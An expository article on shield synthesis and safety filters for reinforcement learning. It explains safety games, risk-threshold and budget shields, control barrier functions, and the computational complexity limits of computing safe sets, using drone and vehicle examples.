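# The computational limits of shield synthesis and real-time safety filtering

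## What shields and safety filters compute, and when

A shield is a program that checks a decision-making agent's actions while the agent runs, and blocks or replaces those that could lead to harm. Engineers build it from a model of how the surroundings respond to actions and a safety rule, for instance that a drone must never hit a building. A safety filter does the same for continuous commands such as thrust or steering angle, and usually changes each command as little as it can. With both techniques, engineers can argue that a system is safe by analysing the shield or filter, whatever the learned controller does. The memory and computing time that shields and filters need can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system.

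Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Bloem and colleagues proposed them in 2015 for systems that respond to a stream of inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to agents that learn by trial and error. Safety filters come from control theory, where researchers address much the same questions using different terms.

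### A drone, a grid and some wind

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) use a delivery drone as an example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the map into cells, with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, and some cells contain buildings. The *state* is what one needs to know about the situation at a given moment, here the cell the drone occupies. The *actions* are to fly north, east, south or west. Wind from the southwest makes the outcome uncertain. A drone that flies north from cell 4A arrives in 4B with probability *p* and drifts into 5B, which contains a building, with probability 1 − *p*. After each step the drone receives a numerical *reward*. In one of their experiments, the reward was positive at the destination, negative for a collision and slightly negative for every step, to discourage delay.

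States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the drone got there. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

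where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The search works by trying things out, and that is where the trouble lies. A drone with no other source of knowledge finds out that 5B is a bad place by flying into it.

A shield is guaranteed to prevent this only where its model is accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover a crash into a crane that the model omits or a wall that a camera misidentifies as sky.

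### Two places to put a shield

A *pre-shield* acts before the agent decides and offers it only safe actions. A *post-shield* waits for the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define both through the risk of an action, meaning the probability of a later violation if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible from then on. With a risk threshold $\delta$, the pre-shield hands over the set

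$$\sigma_{\text{pre}}(s)=\{a : \text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta\},$$

and if no action qualifies it falls back on the least risky ones. The post-shield lets $a$ through if $\text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta$ and otherwise substitutes another action. That can be a fixed one such as braking, or the safe action that the agent itself values most.

Setting $\delta$ to zero forbids all risk within the model, but it can reduce the reward. Könighofer and colleagues ran a drone through a windy grid with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 on the risk of a crash within 20 steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, but the drone with a threshold of 0 took a long detour around a building and ended with a lower reward. The drones with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than those with no shield.

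The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield depends mostly on the learning algorithm. Several popular algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. A post-shield works with almost any algorithm because it only overwrites the output, but it can interfere with learning, since the reward after an override comes from the shield's action rather than the one the agent picked. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt et al., 2023) compared shields in place during training with shields added afterwards, on five systems that included a cruise control and an oil pump. The agents trained under a shield learned a near-optimal strategy within its limits. An agent shielded only after training may have learned an unsafe strategy, which the shield then has to override repeatedly. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement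 Learning* (2025) points out that a minimum-interference shield also risks oscillation at the edge of the safe region, because it does nothing until the last safe moment.

Real drones take motor thrusts and not compass points, so there is no finite list of actions to hand over. The usual safety filter therefore takes the desired input $u_{\text{des}}$ and solves

$$u^\star=\arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to } u \text{ keeping the system safe.}$$

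If the desired input is already safe, the filter returns it unchanged. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this filter with a cruder one that leaves the controller alone until the system reaches the boundary of the safe region, then switches to a fallback controller. The cruder filter is the least restrictive in principle, but it can make the machine jerk back and forth at the boundary.

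It is doubtful that the smallest correction to an unsafe action is also the best one for learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared correction methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. On average, simply replacing unsafe actions worked better than projecting them onto the nearest safe action, though this evidence comes from only two benchmarks.

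### Why one step ahead is not enough

A shield that tested only whether the next cell holds a building would let the drone into 4A, which is empty. In the map fragment that Könighofer and colleagues work through, the drone can leave 4A by flying north or east, and in both cases the wind can push it into 5B, where it would crash. They call a state like this dangerous, because no choice made there rules out a crash, and they mark further cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps. A longer lookahead doesn't solve the problem, because a shield that checks *k* steps can still let the drone into a state from which a crash follows in *k* + 1.

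The shield needs a set of states that the drone never has to leave. To get absolute guarantees, one drops the probabilities and treats the wind as an opponent that always does the worst. This turns the Markov decision process into a *safety game*. Its *winning region* $W$ is the largest set of non-crash states in which the drone always has an action that keeps it in $W$, whatever the wind does. The shield permits exactly these actions. Because $W$ is defined in terms of itself, an algorithm generally cannot decide whether a state belongs to $W$ by inspecting only that state and its neighbours. It has to work backward from the crashes through the whole model.

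The continuous counterpart is the *safe set*, the states from which some control input always keeps the system within its constraints. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before there is anything abnormal to detect. The model car tested by Wang and colleagues drives at between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s on a track of 6 by 4 metres and brakes at no more than 1 m/s². Braking from top speed to the minimum takes (1.5² − 0.1²)/2 = 1.12 metres. If the car is half a metre from the track boundary, pointing straight at it at top speed and not yet turning, it violates no constraint, but it will leave the track whatever the controller does. Even under full braking it reaches the boundary in about 0.4 seconds, and its turning limits let it swing round by only some 13 degrees in that time. At minimum speed the same position would be harmless. The safe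 region that Wang and colleagues compute therefore depends on speed as well as position, and shrinks away from the track edge as speed rises.

Few methods compute the winning region or safe set exactly. An approximation may leave out safe states and actions, which reduces performance, but it must never include unsafe ones. Much of the effect of limited computing power is this kind of conservatism, in which the machine stays safe but is prevented from taking some actions that would also have been safe.

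### Offline cost and step budget

Shields and safety filters can do their computation before the agent runs or while it is running. *Offline work* is the computation done beforehand, measured in time and memory. Every check at run time has to fit within the *step budget*, the time between two control decisions, which is 20 milliseconds for a controller that issues 50 commands a second. A check fits only if its *worst-case execution time*, the longest it can take on the given hardware, is within that budget, so a check that averages 5 milliseconds but occasionally takes 30 does not fit.

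Game-based shields do nearly all of their computation offline. Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and stores the results. At run time, it translates the latest observation into a state of the model and looks up the stored risks for that state.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability follows the same pattern for continuous systems. It solves a partial differential equation, usually on a grid over the state space, to find the largest margin to failure that any control can maintain from each state. States with a non-negative margin form the safe set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) stresses the distinction between constructing such a certificate, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and using it, which requires only evaluating a stored function.

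Control barrier functions are harder to classify. A barrier function is non-negative on a safe set, and some available input can always limit its rate of decrease enough to keep the system there. At run time, the filter adds this condition as a constraint on the input. For many mechanical systems, the result is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A computer can solve it quickly, but must do so at every step. Finding a valid function is the hard part, and Wang and colleagues see no universal method for it. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) names expert knowledge and numerical optimisation as the usual routes, and notes that the resulting sets may be smaller than those from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The main burden is therefore offline, but much of it can be engineering effort and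 lost freedom of movement, which processor hours do not measure.

Predictive safety filters shift computation to run time. They need only a small terminal set offline, such as the neighbourhood of a steady hover. At each step, the filter looks for a trajectory that begins with the proposed input and ends in that set within a fixed horizon. If it finds one, it applies the input; otherwise, it adjusts the input until a safe trajectory exists. Schoellig and colleagues point out that the difficulty of this search depends heavily on the system. With linear dynamics and suitable constraints, the search is a quadratic program. With nonlinear dynamics, it is a nonconvex program, which takes a far less predictable time to solve.

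Methods based on online reachable sets also use some of the time available in each control step. They enclose all states that the system could reach under a proposed action followed by a planned sequence, including the effects of disturbances, and accept the action only if the enclosure avoids unsafe states and ends in a safe region. For common enclosure shapes, the computation grows polynomially with the number of variables, according to Wang and colleagues, though errors accumulate over the horizon and make the check more cautious. Krasowski and colleagues observe that in fast and complex situations there may be no time to compute the full set of safe actions, which leaves a ready-made fail-safe action as the only feasible replacement.

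### Counting states

The offline computation becomes unmanageable as variables are added, because a system with $n$ variables that each take $k$ values has $k^n$ states. This growth is called the *state-space explosion*. The figures assume 100 values per variable and a lookup table with one byte per state, enough to mark each of eight actions as allowed or forbidden. The last column also assumes a computer that visits each state once, at a billion states per second.

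| Variables | States | Memory | One pass through the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 1 MB | 1 millisecond |
| 6 | 10¹² | 1 TB | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ bytes, or 100 million TB | about 3,200 years |

A drone in three dimensions needs six variables for position and velocity, and orientation and rotation rates bring the total to twelve. Storing one bit instead of one byte divides the memory by eight, which is too small a reduction to help at ten variables.

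A coarser grid helps, up to a point. The model car has five variables, and Wang and colleagues solve it on a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million, compared with ten billion if each variable had 100 values. They use fewer values for speed and turn rate and keep the position grid fine. With only ten values per variable, even a ten-variable system would fit into 10 GB, but each cell on a six-metre track would then be 60 centimetres long, more than the half metre that doomed the car above. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit for grid methods on standard hardware at about six variables. For discrete shields, Könighofer and colleagues refer to environments with billions of states, but 30 yes-or-no variables are enough to produce a billion.

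Predictive filters and methods that compute reachable sets online need no such table, because they deal only with the current state and what can follow from it. For the same reason, they must repeat the computation at every step.

### Training with penalties instead

Penalty training requires neither computation. The designer lowers the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe, lets it learn, and then runs the policy with nothing to block its actions. This needs no explicit model of the system, which Krasowski and colleagues consider the main advantage of such methods. But the agent learns by committing violations, and training doesn't guarantee that the finished policy is safe, because penalizing crashes makes them rarer without ruling them out. In another of the drone experiments of Könighofer and colleagues, a second drone tried to cause a collision. The unshielded agent was penalized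 for every violation and eventually learned to avoid collisions, earning about as much reward as the shielded agent. The shielded agent never collided and converged in a fraction of the time. Designers can also combine penalties with a safety check. In the benchmarks of Krasowski and colleagues, training went better when the agent lost some reward each time the check had to intervene.

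## Solving a safety game and the proven limits on its cost

An algorithm finds the winning region of a safety game by elimination. It starts from all states that are not unsafe and removes each one in which every agent action has an environment reply that leads out of the set. It then repeats this on the smaller set, and stops when a pass removes nothing. Write $S$ for the states, $U$ for the unsafe ones and $T(s,a,e)$ for the state that follows $s$ when the agent chooses $a$ and the environment answers with $e$. Then

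$$W_0=S\setminus U,\qquad W_{i+1}=\{s\in W_i:\ \exists a\ \forall e\ \ T(s,a,e)\in W_i\}.$$

The algorithm terminates because a finite set can shrink only finitely many times. If the algorithm removes a state in pass $i$, the environment can force a crash from that state within $i$ steps. The remaining states form the winning region, which is called a fixed point because another pass leaves it unchanged.

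### A vehicle and a wall

Suppose a vehicle drives toward a wall. Its state is a pair $(d,v)$, where $d$ is its distance to the wall, from 0 to 5 cells, and $v$ is its speed, from 0 to 2 cells per step. At each step it either brakes, which lowers its speed by one, or holds its speed. It then advances by its new speed, and may slip one cell further if it was moving when the step began. The vehicle has hit the wall when $d = 0$. A vehicle at rest stays where it is.

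The algorithm starts with the 15 states in which $d$ is at least 1.

Pass 1 removes (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2). At distance 1 and speed 1, braking brings the speed to zero, but a slip still carries the vehicle into the wall. At speed 2, braking leaves a speed of 1, so a slip carries the vehicle two cells, and it hits the wall from distance 1 or 2. Holding is worse in all three states.

Pass 2 removes (3,2). Pass 1 kept this state because braking there cannot cause a crash in the next step. But braking and then slipping leads to (1,1), which is no longer in the set, and holding leads to (1,2) or into the wall.

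Pass 3 removes nothing, and 11 states remain. The table gives the actions that a shield would permit in each of them.

| Distance | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brake or hold | out in pass 1 | out in pass 1 |
| 2 | brake or hold | brake | out in pass 1 |
| 3 | brake or hold | brake | out in pass 2 |
| 4 | brake or hold | brake or hold | brake |
| 5 | brake or hold | brake or hold | brake |

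At distance 5 and speed 2, the shield already forces the vehicle to brake, because holding its speed would leave it two or three cells from the wall, and both of those states are outside the winning region.

The order of moves affects the result. Here the agent acts before it knows whether the vehicle will slip. *AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) uses the opposite order, so the controller sees the environment's move before choosing its own. If the vehicle could sense a slip in advance, it could safely hold at distance 3 and speed 1 whenever the road was dry.

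A program that rereads the whole table in every pass can need as many passes as there are states. It can avoid this by keeping a count, for each state, of the actions it has not yet ruled out. When the program removes a state, it traces the transitions into that state backward and rules out the actions they belong to. It then removes any state whose count has reached zero. The program handles each transition once, so its running time is linear in the size of the game graph, which is the bound that Könighofer and colleagues give for the backward computation. The vehicle's game graph has at most 15 × 2 × 2 = 60 transitions.

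### From worst cases to risk

In this game a slip that happens once in a million steps counts as much as one that happens every time. If the probabilities are known, a shield can limit the risk of each action instead, as in the drone experiments with thresholds. Let $x_h(s)$ be the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps from $s$. It is 1 for unsafe states. For all others $x_0(s)=0$ and

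$$x_h(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x_{h-1}(s').$$

The program uses dynamic programming, computing the values for one step, then using them to compute the values for two steps, and so on. The sum for an action $a$ is its risk, which the shield compares with the threshold $\delta$. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the computation time is linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

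If the vehicle slips with probability 0.1, the risk is 0.1 at (1,1), 1 at (1,2), 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 at (2,2) and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 at (3,2). Holding at (5,2) has a risk of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.028, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows it. Holding at (4,2) has a risk of 0.271, so the shield blocks it.

Most applications need a finite horizon because an event with a small fixed probability per step becomes almost certain over unlimited time, so a shield without a finite horizon would be nearly as strict as the worst-case one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest using the length of the mission or the expected battery life as the horizon.

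However, a threshold on each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a chain of four steps. In each step, action A is harmless and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1, and the overall risk must not exceed 0.1. After B the agent could always play A, so the smallest achievable risk of choosing B is 0.1 and the shield permits it. The same holds at every step, so the shield never blocks an agent that always picks B, and that agent fails with probability $1-0.9^4\approx 0.34$, more than three times the limit. Each check counts only the lowest risk achievable from that step on, and leaves out the risk the agent has already taken.

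Neither of the two obvious remedies is good in general. A shield could forbid B altogether, but in other models the same rule would leave the agent with no action. Or it could allow B only once. Könighofer and colleagues consider such shields conservative and hard to compute, and they accept the weaker guarantee. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, note that the usual search for the most permissive policy of this kind, with one fixed set of allowed actions per state, is NP-hard.

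Heck and colleagues also prove that making every agent safe sometimes conflicts with leaving safe agents alone. In one example, a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, under an overall risk limit of 0.5. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that would take it in both is certain to die. If an agent in the left room picks the fatal action and the shield blocks it, the shield may be interfering with an agent that was within the limit. If the shield allows it, the shield has to block the fatal action in the right room, which interferes with an agent that would take the fatal action only there. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model like this one in which no shield can make every agent safe and also leave every safe agent alone. With a limit of 0 the conflict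 disappears, which is why the shields of the worst-case game can do both.

### A budget for risk

The shield in the two rooms lacks one piece of information, namely what the agent would have done after the other result of the toss. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the agent declare it in advance. They add a number $q$ to the state, the risk that the agent may still run from here on. At the start $q$ equals the overall limit $\lambda$. In each step the agent chooses its action, or a probability $\pi(a)$ for each action, together with a budget $\alpha(s')$ for every state $s'$ that may come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

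$$\sum_a \pi(a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s')\le q,\qquad \alpha(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the smallest achievable risk from $s'$, and it is 1 for unsafe states. The agent may shift its allowed risk between possible next states, but the average cannot exceed its current allowance, and each state $s'$ must receive at least $\beta(s')$.

The average budget never rises above $\lambda$, and a crash always uses up a budget of 1. This guarantees that the probability of having crashed by any given step is at most $\lambda$.

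In the four-step chain, the limit is 0.1. Choosing B uses 0.1 × 1 of this budget for the possible failure, which leaves 0 for the state after a success, so only A satisfies the conditions from then on. The agent can also spread the risk by taking B with probability one half, which leaves a budget of about 0.053 for the next step. In the two rooms, budgets of 1 for the left and 0 for the right average 0.5, and the shield can then identify which agent is acting. The impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues still holds, because it concerns shields that have access only to the agent's past and present choices.

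The first addition to the computation is $\beta$, which must be a true upper bound on the unlimited-horizon risk. Ordinary dynamic programming approaches this risk from below, so stopping early underestimates it. Linear programming gives the exact values in polynomial time but is inefficient in practice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which approaches the risk from both above and below.

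The larger addition is the budget itself, which makes a finite model infinite because each state now comes with a real number. With the budget rounded to 100 levels, a model of 100,000 states would grow to 10 million state-budget pairs, and an action with two possible successors would allow 10,000 ways of assigning budgets to them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid listing these pairs by training a neural network to choose actions and budgets together. Any policy the network learns satisfies the safety limit, so imperfect training only reduces the reward.

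They tested the method on small grid worlds, a streaming buffer and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, not counting the positions of the coins, which don't affect safety. The agent stayed within its risk limit in every test, both during and after training. It learned somewhat more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly on a map where the direct route led through lava. It earned more reward than an agent trained with an automatically adjusted penalty. The test environments were modest in size, and the method needs the exact transition probabilities.

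The shield can also track accumulated risk itself, so the agent doesn't have to supply budgets. Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield, which adds up the risk along the observed path and allows only the safest actions once the total exceeds the limit. It never restricts a safe agent, but it doesn't make every agent safe. Their pessimistic shield does, but in their experiments it permitted no more than the worst-case shield. As described, the computation for each decision grows with the length of the history, though a program can keep a running total and add only the latest step. A third design starts strict and gradually allows more choices based on recorded runs, as long as the shield stays safe. It can need many recorded runs, and it may update only between runs, because updating during a run can let unsafe policies through, as Heck and colleagues prove.

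Exact probabilities are rarely available. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from samples, put a range around each estimate and use the worst values in those ranges to calculate the risk counted against the budget. The limit then holds with the same confidence as the ranges, but every update of $\beta$ requires an additional optimisation over the ranges. *ProSh* (2025) uses no model and also learns the risk estimates. This weakens the guarantee by up to $\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the error of the learned estimate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future costs. At $\gamma=0.99$ this multiplies the error by 99, so an error of 0.001 could nearly double a limit of 0.1.

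### Games described by circuits

Linear time is fast for a graph with 60 transitions, but engineers usually don't write down a large model state by state. They list the variables and the rules that update them, much as a few sentences above described all 18 states of the vehicle. Brenguier and colleagues use a simple format of this kind, a digital circuit with latches (one-bit memory cells), input wires set by the controller, input wires set by the environment, and an output that signals an error. A circuit with $n$ latches has $2^n$ states. One can always write out the graph and run the elimination algorithm, but this takes time exponential in the size of the circuit.

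No algorithm can solve every safety game given as a circuit in polynomial time, because the problem is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time $2^{p(n)}$, where $n$ is the length of the input and $p$ is some polynomial. A problem in EXPTIME is complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time.

The proof turns a computation into a game. It uses alternating machines, which are Turing machines (idealised computers with a tape and a read-write head) in which two players choose some of the moves. The "existential" player chooses in some control states and the "universal" player in others, and the machine accepts its input if the existential player can force it into an accepting state. If such a machine uses only polynomially many tape cells, the latches of a circuit can hold the entire tape, the head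 position and the control state, while the gates compute one machine step. Polynomially many gates are enough, since a tape cell changes only when the head is on it. The environment's wires carry the existential choices, the agent's wires carry the universal ones, and the error output switches on when the machine accepts. The agent can then stay safe for ever exactly when the machine does not accept, so a fast algorithm for circuit games would quickly decide whether any such machine accepts its input.

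These machines can solve any problem solvable in exponential time. An exponentially long computation can be written as a table in which row $t$ shows the tape at time $t$. The table is too large to store, but two players can check its result by arguing about one cell at a time. The existential player claims that a certain cell in the last row contains the accepting symbol, and names the three neighbouring symbols in the previous row that would produce it. The universal player picks one of the three to challenge, and they continue in this way until they reach the first row, which they compare with the input. If the original claim was false, at least one of the three symbols is false each time, so the universal player can keep challenging a false symbol until the comparison with the input exposes it. The players only need to remember the current claim. A position in a table with $2^m$ rows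 and $2^m$ columns takes only $2m$ bits, so polynomial memory is enough.

### Rules written in temporal logic

So far the safety rule has been a list of forbidden states, but many rules concern the order of events. Engineers often write these in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always" (G), "eventually" (F), "next" (X) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. For example, $G(r\to F\,g)$ means that a grant $g$ eventually follows every request $r$. Synthesis is the problem of finding a controller that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow like $2^{2^{p(n)}}$, where $n$ is the length of the formula and $p$ is a polynomial.

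The first exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run and checks it. The automaton has to record which parts of the formula must still come true, and a formula of length $n$ can produce about $2^n$ combinations. This automaton can guess, for instance, which of two alternatives will hold later. A controller has to act before it can see whether a guess was right, so the game needs a deterministic automaton, which follows all possible guesses at once. Its states are essentially sets of the guessing automaton's states, and $2^n$ states have $2^{2^n}$ subsets. *Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2020) calls this step, determinization, a known bottleneck.

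A memory game shows that the blow-up is sometimes unavoidable. The environment sends any number of $n$-bit codes, then a marker, then one more code, and the controller must say whether that last code occurred before. A formula of polynomial length can express this by comparing the codes bit by bit. But a correct controller has to remember exactly which codes it has seen, so it needs a different memory state for each possible set of codes. There are 8 codes and 256 sets for $n=3$, and 1,024 codes and about $10^{308}$ sets for $n=10$.

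A wrong answer in this game can be detected after finitely many steps, so the rule is a pure safety rule. Leaving out "eventually" and similar demands therefore doesn't remove the second exponential. Cimatti and colleagues report the same for Safety LTL, a restricted logic for such rules, though its synthesis can use efficient tools for automata on finite runs.

Cimatti and colleagues restrict the language further, to formulas that combine "always" with operators that have a deadline, as in "a grant follows every request within $k$ steps". At the deadline, one can restate this rule as a condition on the past, that if there was a request $k$ steps ago, there must have been a grant since. Because the past is already known, a simple monitor can check this condition without guessing. Such formulas can therefore be translated directly into a deterministic game described by variables, without building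 an explicit automaton. The number of states in the game can still be exponential in the number of variables.

GR(1) (generalised reactivity of rank 1) is a fragment that retains some "eventually". Besides safety rules, it allows demands of the form "if certain things happen again and again, then certain other things must happen again and again". For example, if the charging dock becomes free again and again, the drone must return to it again and again. Every part refers only to the present state or to the present and next states, so no determinization is needed. Jacobs and Bloem (2016), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition*, describe a game graph exponential in the size of the formula, which can be solved in time quadratic in the size of the graph. Twenty yes-or-no variables produce about a million states, so the quadratic step could take on the order of $10^{12}$ operations, whereas a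 pure safety game takes linear time. Cimatti and colleagues give a cubic bound, but they count operations on whole sets of states, which are not comparable with single steps.

The doubly exponential bound applies to the length of the formula, so it is often less of a problem for shields, whose rules can be short. "Never enter a cell with a building" needs no automaton, and "answer every request within five steps" needs only a small counter. The number of model states is multiplied by the number of automaton states, so for short rules the size of the model dominates. The second exponential becomes a problem when enforcing the rule requires tracking a lot of history, or when engineers also encode the environment's behaviour in the formula.

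### Incomplete information and several controllers

All these results assume that the shield can observe the full current state. If it can't, it has to track every state the system could be in and permit an action only if the action is safe in all of them. If the vehicle's shield measures distance but not speed, it has to distinguish up to 5 × 7 = 35 sets of possible states, because the three speeds form seven non-empty sets at each of the five distances. In general, $N$ states form $2^N-1$ non-empty sets, so the game can be exponentially large even in the size of the written-out graph.

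When the model includes probabilities, the shield needs a probability for each possible state, and there are infinitely many such distributions. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing policies for these models is hard or even undecidable (no algorithm can give the correct answer in all cases). A shield can avoid this problem by blocking some safe actions, and researchers have built such shields for non-trivial examples.

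Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that undecidability also arises without probabilities when several controllers share the work and each has its own sensors. Their proof gives two controllers a task that can be fulfilled only by simulating a Turing machine. Each controller must print the machine's successive memory contents after its own start signal, and neither sees when the other started. The outputs must agree if the controllers started together, and if one started a step earlier, it must be exactly one step ahead. Since neither controller knows which case applies, both can be sure of meeting these conditions only by following the true computation, however long it runs. If the task also forbids the machine from halting, the controllers can succeed exactly when the machine runs for ever, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

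Synthesis is much easier when there is a single controller and only the environment has several players. Finkbeiner and Gölz (2017), in *Synthesis in Distributed Environments*, study safety rules in this setting, assuming that players share everything they know whenever they interact. One of their examples is a safe whose lock may open only after two employees have each confirmed their identity. With up to two environment players, synthesis takes polynomial time in the size of the system description. With a fixed number of three or more it is NP-complete, and if the number grows with the description it is EXPTIME-complete. Exact synthesis is therefore decidable for a central shield that gathers reports from several machines, but undecidable in general for independent shields with separate views. Designers of decentralised shields settle for less than the general solution.

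### What the bounds rule out

An EXPTIME-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. This follows, without any unproven assumption, from the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that exponential time solves problems that polynomial time cannot. A polynomial-time algorithm for circuit games would give one for every problem in EXPTIME, contradicting the theorem. NP-hardness is weaker evidence that the search for the most permissive policies is hard, because that search would become easy if P equaled NP. Hardly anyone expects this, but nobody has disproved it. These bounds apply only to time, and whether circuit games can be solved with polynomial memory is an open question.

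The bounds apply to methods that always give an exact answer. An algorithm that sometimes returns "unknown", or that computes only part of the winning region, can be fast without contradicting them. In the vehicle example, a shield that permits only braking is safe starting from any of the 11 states in the winning region and needs no table of permitted actions, but it never lets the vehicle cruise. The bounds also limit penalty training, because no training procedure can reliably find a safe policy for every circuit game in polynomial time, and penalty training remains practical because it doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

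An engineer can't infer from these theorems how hard the safety game for a given drone or vehicle will be to solve. The hardness proof uses circuits that simulate arbitrary computers, whereas a real machine has far more structure, with many variables that hardly influence one another. Jacobs and Bloem attribute the slow uptake of synthesis to both the worst-case bounds and a lack of algorithms that are efficient in the average case. Researchers have no agreed definition of an average safety game from which to prove a bound, so evidence on typical cases has to come from experiments. Brenguier and colleagues' program, which represents sets of states by formulas, handled circuits with several tens of latches, and 40 latches give about $10^{12}$ possible states.

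## Making the model smaller before synthesis

A table of every state in a 40-latch game would fill a terabyte. Solvers can still handle some games of this size because many states differ only in ways that don't affect safety, so a program can process them together. Solvers can group states with formulas, and engineers can leave out irrelevant variables or merge neighbouring points of a continuous space into cells.

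### Storing sets of states as diagrams

A binary decision diagram is a flowchart for answering a yes-or-no question about a state. It tests the state's bits one at a time, in a fixed order, until it reaches a yes or a no. The program that builds it merges identical parts and deletes any test whose two outcomes lead to the same place. To store a set of states, the program stores the diagram for deciding whether a state is in the set. The diagram for the set of all states needs no tests, however many states there are.

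Suppose two drones share an airspace of $2^n$ cells, numbered in binary, and a state is unsafe when both are in the same cell. The diagram then has to check whether two $n$-bit numbers $x$ and $y$ are equal. With the order $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$, it compares one pair of bits at a time. Each pair needs three tests, one for $x_i$ and one for $y_i$ after each outcome of $x_i$, so the diagram has $3n$ tests. If the diagram tests all of $x$ first, it needs a separate branch for every value of $x$ before it reaches $y$, and it has $3\cdot 2^n-3$ tests. For 20-bit numbers, the first order needs 60 tests and the second about 3.1 million.

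Solvers therefore search extensively for a good order, but some functions have none. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the middle bit of the product of two $n$-bit numbers needs a diagram of exponential size in every order, so rules that multiply two state variables can require very large diagrams. Most functions have no small diagram, because there are $2^{2^n}$ different functions of $n$ bits and far fewer small diagrams. The method works only because functions that describe engineered systems are unusually regular.

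A solver can run the elimination algorithm directly on these diagrams. It takes the diagram for the current set $W_i$ and substitutes the circuit's update rules for the latches, which gives a diagram for the condition that the next state lies in $W_i$. It then eliminates the environment's input wires by requiring the condition to hold for both values of each wire, and the agent's wires by requiring it to hold for at least one. Each pass handles all states at once, and the algorithm computes the exact winning region from the circuit. But eliminating a wire combines two diagrams into one that can be as large as the product of their sizes, so a solver can run out of memory partway through even when the first and last diagrams are small.

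AbsSynthe, the solver by Brenguier and colleagues, adds abstraction refinement to reduce this risk. In outline, such a solver starts with a coarse game that tracks only a few facts about the latches and groups all states that agree on them. The environment may choose which state in a group the system is in. This only makes the game harder for the agent, so an agent that can stay safe in the coarse game can also stay safe in the real one. If the agent can't stay safe in the coarse game, the grouping may be too coarse, so the solver tracks more facts and tries again. In bad cases it ends up tracking every latch, and the earlier rounds are wasted.

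The reactive synthesis competition has compared solvers on safety circuits since 2014, ranking them by the number of circuits they solve within a time limit. Programs based on decision diagrams, such as AbsSynthe, led the safety track in its early rounds. An engineer can't conclude much about a new model from this ranking, because two circuits with the same number of latches can need diagrams of very different sizes.

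Diagrams also become less effective when the model includes probabilities. A diagram of a set needs only two endpoints, yes and no, but a diagram of a table of risks needs one for every distinct value, so there is less to merge. TempestPy, the Python library by Pranger and Könighofer, computes its shields on models that list every state instead of using diagrams. They say this restricts it to small state spaces, and they plan to add symbolic methods.

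### Where the "billions of states" come from

Könighofer and colleagues write that state-of-the-art shielding can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. They cite *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) for the first claim. Its experiments also appear in an earlier version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018). The largest ones use the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase him.

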